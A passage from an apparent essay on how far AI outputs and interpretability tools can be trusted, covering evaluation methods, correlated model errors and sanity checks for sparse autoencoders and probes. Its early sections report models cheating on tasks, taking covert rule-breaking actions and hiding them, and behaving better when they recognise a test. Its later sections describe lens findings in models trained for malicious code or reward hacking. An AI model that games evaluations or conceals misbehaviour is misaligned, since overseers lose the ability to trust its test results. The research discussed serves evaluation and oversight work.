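METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, but this may underestimate the model, which might have been able to do some of those tasks honestly. Undetected cheating would inflate the estimate. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval in the middle row is so wide. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

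### Recognising a test

It is reasonable to suspect that a language model can detect when it is being tested and behave better because of it. A thermometer gives the same reading whether or not someone is testing it. Critics can dispute whether the test pulses fed to Weber's gravitational-wave bar resembled a real signal, but nobody suspected that the bar responded better to the pulses because they were a test.

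In September 2025 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported an attempt to train models not to take covert actions, such as breaking a rule and hiding it. In their tests, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the models' written reasoning often referred to the possibility of a test. The researchers found evidence that this awareness itself reduced covert actions, and they could not rule out that it accounted for part of the improvement.

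METR likewise observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the test environment. The model misbehaved fairly openly, which somewhat reassured METR because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would catch worse tendencies. Passing more checks makes an ordinary instrument more trustworthy, but METR said it might become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to avoid detection.

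Suppose a model passes 300 safety tests without a failure. If the tests were like real use, the 95 percent upper limit on its failure rate would be about one percent. Now suppose the model recognises 90 percent of them as tests and behaves well whenever it does. Only the other 30 show how it behaves when it does not suspect a test, and 30 passes give an upper limit of about 10 percent. Adding more tests that the model recognises would not lower that limit.

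Testers of language models have to keep test material secret from the model being tested. LIGO had a similar problem with its own members, so it kept the false signal of 2010 secret from most of the people who had to analyse it.

### The same wrong answer

If a model's score on questions with known answers is a poor guide to its accuracy on a question whose answer is unknown, a user can put that question to a second model and compare the answers. The value of this check, called convergence, depends on whether the two models make independent errors.

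In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models agree when they are wrong, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. One had 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, and the other had 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. For every pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often both chose the same wrong option.

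When two models both got a four-option question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, against a third for random choice. On the other leaderboard, the average was 42 percent, against about 13 percent for random choice. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

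Some of this agreement arises because one wrong answer is often more tempting than the others, so even two students who had never met might both choose it. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) allowed for this using 38 models and ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was, then measured how much more often the pair failed together than this predicted. On their scale, 0 means no more than chance and 1 is the maximum.

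The researchers also measured how different the models were by running their answers to unrelated open-ended questions through a compression program. If the program can shorten one model's text further after processing another's, the two texts share patterns. After correcting for which characters each model used, the researchers found that the most similar pairs averaged 0.167 on the scale of shared failure and the least similar averaged 0.086. Choosing dissimilar models is therefore associated with about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers, but does not eliminate it.

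### What a second model adds

Kim and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how much agreement between models should raise confidence in their answer. For a typical pair from different companies on the four-option questions, their regressions imply that the models agree on about 69 percent of all questions. Both are right on 59 percent, and both give the same wrong answer on 10 percent. Each model alone is right about 71 percent of the time.

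An answer from one of these models therefore has a 71 percent chance of being correct. If the second model agrees, the chance rises to 59/69, or 86 percent. If the errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, both models would be right on 51 percent of questions and would share a wrong answer on less than 3 percent, so agreement would raise the chance to 95 percent. Agreement thus multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.4, instead of the 7.5 expected under those assumptions. In the model used for the blood platelets, a factor of 2.4 corresponds to a probability of a common source of roughly 0.3 to 0.4.

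Part of that common source is that some questions are hard for every model. Knowing this doesn't help the user, who doesn't know which questions those are. Questions that nobody can check are also likely to be harder than average.

More models do not help much either. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had six leading models judge which of two answers was better. Their errors had an average correlation ρ of 0.44, where 0 would mean no correlation and 1 would mean that they always erred together. The number of independent judges that n correlated ones are worth is

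n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

which for these six is 6/3.2, or about 1.9. However many judges of this kind someone added, they would never be worth more than 1/0.44, or 2.3. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) similarly finds that a large committee with shared errors keeps a rate of error above zero.

A majority vote among models can be less accurate than one of the models voting. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) compared 15 models on legal questions. The majority was right on 84.3 percent of them, and the best single model on 90.5 percent. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. The comparison slightly favors the single model, because people need an answer key to identify the best one. But on 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model chose the right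 answer, and the majority often did not.

### Checks with different weaknesses

Agreement between models would be more informative if they had learned from different data, but this is hard to arrange because developers draw on much the same public writing. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of models that anyone can download. The experiment did not identify why the correlation was so low. The downloadable models were also less accurate, so adding them did not always improve the majority's verdict.

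Mathematics has a much better second instrument, the formal proof checker, which is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. People can read and test the small part of the program that applies the rules, so it has a theory of operation. It also has not learned anything from the writing that may have misled the model. The main remaining risk is that the formal statement does not mean what its readers think. In the proof language Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 when the numbers are natural numbers (0, 1, 2, ...), so a model could prove a theorem that is true only because of that convention. A mathematician therefore still has to check the statement, but not the proof, which may be hundreds of times longer.

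Laboratory measurements can do the same for claims about the physical world. If a model predicts that a new compound melts at 150°C because of a mistake it learned from a textbook, that mistake will not affect a thermometer's reading. This independence is easy to lose. If the same model also writes the program that analyses the measurements, or decides which of them to discard, a mistaken expectation could affect both the prediction and the result.

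### Instrument or witness?

A language model answers in sentences, so it is unclear whether believing it is more like reading a thermometer or taking someone's word. *Taking It Not at Face Value* (Iizuka 2024) sets out what each view requires. On the instrument view, which draws on the philosopher Ernest Sosa, the instrument must be reliable in the situation, and the user needs a good reason to assume that it is. That reason can be the word of someone knowledgeable or a record of good results, which benchmarks are meant to provide for language models.

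On most accounts of testimony, a witness must have something that machines seem to lack, such as beliefs, intentions or responsibility for what they say. Billy Wheeler has proposed requiring only that the source can deceive people or withhold information when the situation calls for it. Iizuka doubted that chatbots such as ChatGPT had this ability. METR's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes concealed its misbehaviour makes that doubt harder to maintain, but it does not settle whether the model believes or intends anything.

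Iizuka prefers to classify beliefs by what the user does. Someone who takes an answer at face value treats the model as a witness, and someone who interprets it treats the model as an instrument. Users can also filter what they are told. If a model is right 60 percent of the time and its user can tell true answers from false ones 90 percent of the time, then

(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.93,

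so 93 percent of the answers that the user believes are true. This works well for a translation that the user can nearly judge alone. On a question that nobody can check, the user may do no better than a coin toss. Replacing 0.9 and 0.1 with 0.5 gives 60 percent, and the filter has added nothing.

Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, argues that the opaque AI applications scientists use, such as image classifiers, fit neither the role of a trusted colleague nor that of an instrument. Scientists have to trust their colleagues because they cannot check everything their colleagues do, and they can place this kind of trust only in someone who can answer for what they did. Scientists may also rely on an instrument they do not understand, provided that somebody trustworthy understands it and takes responsibility for it. An opaque AI system cannot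 take responsibility for what it does, and nobody understands it well enough to take responsibility for it as an expert would for an instrument. The same argument seems to apply to language models used in research.

Requiring users to understand an instrument fully before trusting it seems too strict, since the Jesuits had good grounds for believing in Jupiter's moons before Kepler explained the telescope. Requiring someone to take responsibility for the result is easier to defend. A laboratory that publishes a model's answer can report how it tested the model, which harness it used and how it counted cheating, and can withdraw the answer if those tests prove faulty. But it can vouch for the model only under conditions like those it tested, and real use may differ from them if the model can recognise a test.

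## Tools for looking inside neural networks

A laboratory could vouch for a language model more confidently if someone understood how the model produces its answers. Interpretability researchers seek that understanding by studying the numbers inside a network while it runs. If they succeed, they will have the theory of operation that Duede says learned models lack. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described its tools in March 2025 as a "microscope". Users of these tools have the same problem as early microscopists, who could not always tell whether a structure was in the specimen or came from the instrument.

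### Turning activity into features

When a language model processes a word, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. In Pythia-6.9b, a freely available model with about 7 billion weights, each list has 4,096 numbers. A single number rarely has a clear meaning. Many researchers think that a network represents each concept as a direction, meaning a pattern across the whole list, and that only a few of these patterns are active at a time.

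A sparse autoencoder is a simpler network that looks for such directions. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used a typical procedure in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*.

1. Run the model on 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and record the activations at one layer.
2. Convert each list into one 64 times as long, which for Pythia-6.9b has 262,144 numbers, and set all but the 32 largest to zero. Each position in the longer list is a feature.
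3. Rebuild the original list x from the 32 active features, as x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f₃₂d₃₂, where f is a feature's value and d its direction.
4. Adjust the conversion and the directions until the rebuilt lists are close to the originals.
5. Collect the passages that activate a feature most strongly, and have a language model write a label for it.
6. Mark words in other passages, and have a language model use the label to judge whether those words really activated the feature. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1.

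Step 2 produces a description with 32 features whether or not the network works that way. The error in step 3 measures how well the description fits, but a good fit does not show that the network uses those features.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) links features into attribution graphs, which trace how features affect one another between a prompt and the model's answer. The graphs are only partial, and the paper treats them as hypotheses to test by perturbing the model.

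### Networks that have learned nothing

Interpretability researchers can test a tool by also running it on a copy of the network with random weights. The copy has the same architecture but has learned nothing. If the tool shows the same thing in both networks, its output is not evidence of what the original network learned.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that seem to matter to an image classifier's decision. The simplest kind shows how much the score for a label such as "bird" would change if each pixel changed slightly. The researchers randomised the network's weights one layer after another, starting from the output, and redrew the maps each time. The simple maps changed, but maps from a popular method called guided backpropagation stayed almost the same even when the whole network was random. They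 looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks outlines without using the network.

A second test used networks trained on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95 percent of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. The maps produced by guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the images. The outline of a bird looks like a good explanation of why a network recognised a bird, so judging the maps by eye had been a poor test.

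*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replied that the result of a sanity check depends on the task. Its experiments used images with more than one object, only one of which determined the correct label. Guided backpropagation highlighted that object, and its maps for a random network looked clearly different. This supports using the method on images of that kind, but using it on other images still requires a separate check.

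Heap and colleagues applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders. They compared trained Pythia models of several sizes with versions with random weights. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, so that no word had a consistent representation. They scored 100 features from each autoencoder. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest model, the random networks scored noticeably lower than the trained one.

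One feature from an untrained network helps explain this. It responded to the word "trainers" in passages about tennis coaches, running shoes and simulation equipment. Every occurrence of "trainers" enters the network as the same list of numbers, and the random layers probably scramble that list without erasing what distinguishes it from the lists for other words. The autoencoder can then pick out the word.

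The feature is present in the network's activations, but it comes from the text, not from anything the network learned. Like the oil in the infrared spectra, it does little harm if researchers know to expect it. They can use a random network to see what the text alone contributes.

Heap and colleagues found a difference between trained and random networks that was not visible in the average scores. They used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. Entropy is 0 bits for a feature that responds to one word and 3 bits for one that responds equally to eight. The spread increased in later layers of trained networks but not of random ones. Some features in the trained model responded to many different words and still fitted their labels well, as one would expect of features that represent abstract concepts.

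*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites a paper by its earlier title, "Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers". The paper's later title identifies the scores as the problem, which fits the evidence better. The paper does not claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones.

### A dead salmon in the scanner

In 2009 a group of neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity seemed to track the emotions in the pictures. The group had deliberately skipped the correction for the number of spots tested. If each of 10,000 independent spots has a one-in-1,000 chance of a false positive, you can expect about ten false positives.

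*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem in a worse form, and proposes random networks as a routine test. Its experiments use probes, simple classifiers that try to read some property from a network's activations. If a probe does well on the trained network, the researcher repeats the procedure on many random networks and calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks).

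With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/101, or about 1 percent.

One experiment used 1,000 sentences from film reviews and BERT, an early language model. Probes on every layer of the trained model predicted whether a review was positive much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on random networks. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on random networks. The other layers may still contain this information, because much of it is already in the representation of each word before the first layer, and even random layers pass it on.

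A third experiment used a probe to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The representations that enter Pythia-160m's first layer already accounted for about 45 percent of the variation. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38 percent, and the trained final layers did clearly better than the random ones. A researcher who compared the probe only with guessing would have credited the layers with information that was already in their input.

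Some researchers would answer that these faults belong to particular methods and that better methods will fix them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that many of the fixes so far, such as limiting a probe's complexity, are statistical precautions, so it would make sense to apply them generally.

### Changing a feature and watching the answer

Researchers can change a feature inside a network and check whether the network's answer changes as they predicted. Hacking's biologist intervened in a similar way by injecting fluid into a cell.

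In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported many such experiments in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, assigns each word in the model's vocabulary a direction at each layer. To find these directions, they calculated how a small change in the activations would affect the model's later output, and averaged the effect over 1,000 prompts.

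The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. They then measured how strongly the activations pointed in the "spider" and "ant" directions and swapped the two amounts, changing nothing else. This changed the model's answer from 8 to 6.

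On 50 prompts with an unspoken middle step like this one, the exchange produced the predicted answer 54 percent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Exchanging the answers directly worked only in later layers, about 17 percent further through the network. This suggests that the model used the animal to work out the number, and that the first exchange did not work merely because the "ant" direction contains a trace of "6".

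In another test the group replaced one concept with another, such as France with China, in prompts about attributes such as capital, language and continent. The predicted answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the change. Most failures occurred where the lens had shown the original concept only weakly. This supports the lens, because its readings helped to predict when the intervention would work.

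The important similarity between these experiments and the injection is that anyone can see the answer "6" without the lens. But a biologist can also examine the needle and the screw without a microscope, whereas the group found the "spider" direction only through the lens. Another difference is that changing the activations can push the network into a route it does not normally use, and earlier researchers have mistaken such effects for the network's own mechanism. Researchers can also wrongly conclude that the network does not use a part, because removing it may change nothing if another part takes over.

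Gurnee and colleagues partly answered the first difficulty by finding directions for the middle steps without the lens. For each concept, they averaged the activations over prompts that implied it in different ways, then subtracted the average for all the concepts. They then used the lens to split each direction into a part that the lens could describe, typically 10 to 15 percent of the direction's variance, and a remainder. Exchanging the first part gave the predicted answer on 61 percent of 90 prompts. Exchanging the remainder did so on 28 percent, and on 6 percent when they stopped the concept from re-entering the part that the lens describes. This makes it unlikely that the concepts are artifacts of the lens, although the comparison still relied on the lens to divide the directions.

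The lens may also help testers find out which tests a model has recognised. During some safety evaluations it showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", and removing the directions for those words sometimes brought out bad behaviour not otherwise seen. Testers would still have to show that the model behaved badly because it no longer recognised the test, and not because the removal had damaged it.

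### Test objects with a known structure

Hacking trusted the image of the lettered grid because people had made the grid with the pattern that the image showed. Heap and colleagues made comparable test data for sparse autoencoders by generating lists of 256 numbers from 512 known directions, with about five active in each list. Autoencoders trained on these lists recovered the directions almost perfectly if they had enough features and the penalty for using many features at once was neither too weak nor too strong.

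Nobody knows the true directions in a real language model, so researchers cannot use them to check whether the penalty is right. A researcher who adjusts the penalty until the expected features appear is like a microscopist who adjusts the light until an insect scale shows the expected number of lines. The test on artificial data also favored the autoencoder, because the data was a sum of a few directions, as the autoencoder assumes. The grid was a fairer test in this respect, because its makers did not choose the letters to suit the microscope.

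Researchers often test an explanation of a network by switching off everything the explanation leaves out and checking whether the output stays the same. Even in a tiny network, two different explanations can pass this test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a network with an input X that is 0 or 1, and two parts, A and B, that each copy it. The output is 1 if either part is 1. If researchers switch off B, the output still equals X, so the explanation that A alone produces the output passes. The explanation that B alone produces it passes for the same reason. Preferring the simpler explanation does not help, because the two are equally simple.

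A different intervention shows which explanation is right. If X is 0 and someone forces A to be 1, the output becomes 1, but the explanation that mentions only B predicts 0. Forcing B to be 1 rules out the explanation that mentions only A in the same way, leaving only the one that includes both. The tester knew which interventions to try because they knew this network's structure, but finding the right intervention in a large network is an unsolved problem.

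Testing the lens on models trained to have a particular habit is closer to real use. When Gurnee and colleagues applied it to a model disposed to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". In a model trained to exploit biases in the system that scores its answers, the lens showed "reward" and "bias". The researchers knew how these models would behave but not how training had produced the behaviour inside them, so the test shows that the lens can reveal a hidden tendency, but not that it describes the mechanism correctly.

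### Do different tools make different mistakes?

Hacking's argument from coincidence would apply if several interpretability tools showed the same structure and their errors were independent, but there is reason to doubt that the errors are independent. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects studies in which saliency maps, probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit-tracing methods all gave plausible explanations of random networks. Many of these tools analyze the same activations, which reflect the same input text, and several assume that concepts are represented as directions. An attribution graph depends even more closely on the method that found its features, because any mistaken feature carries over into the graph.

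The Jacobian lens is more independent of a sparse autoencoder than a second autoencoder would be, because it calculates directions from their effects on the output instead of fitting them to reconstruct the activations. If the lens and an autoencoder both found a "spider" direction in the same layer, that would be better evidence than agreement between two autoencoders. They could still share an error if the network does not represent the concept as a direction.

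Researchers can estimate part of this dependence by counting how often two tools report the same mechanism in the same random network. A laboratory could use platelets that lack dense bodies as a similar control. The estimate might be too low for trained networks, because training can create duplicate routes like A and B that mislead both tools and that random networks may lack.
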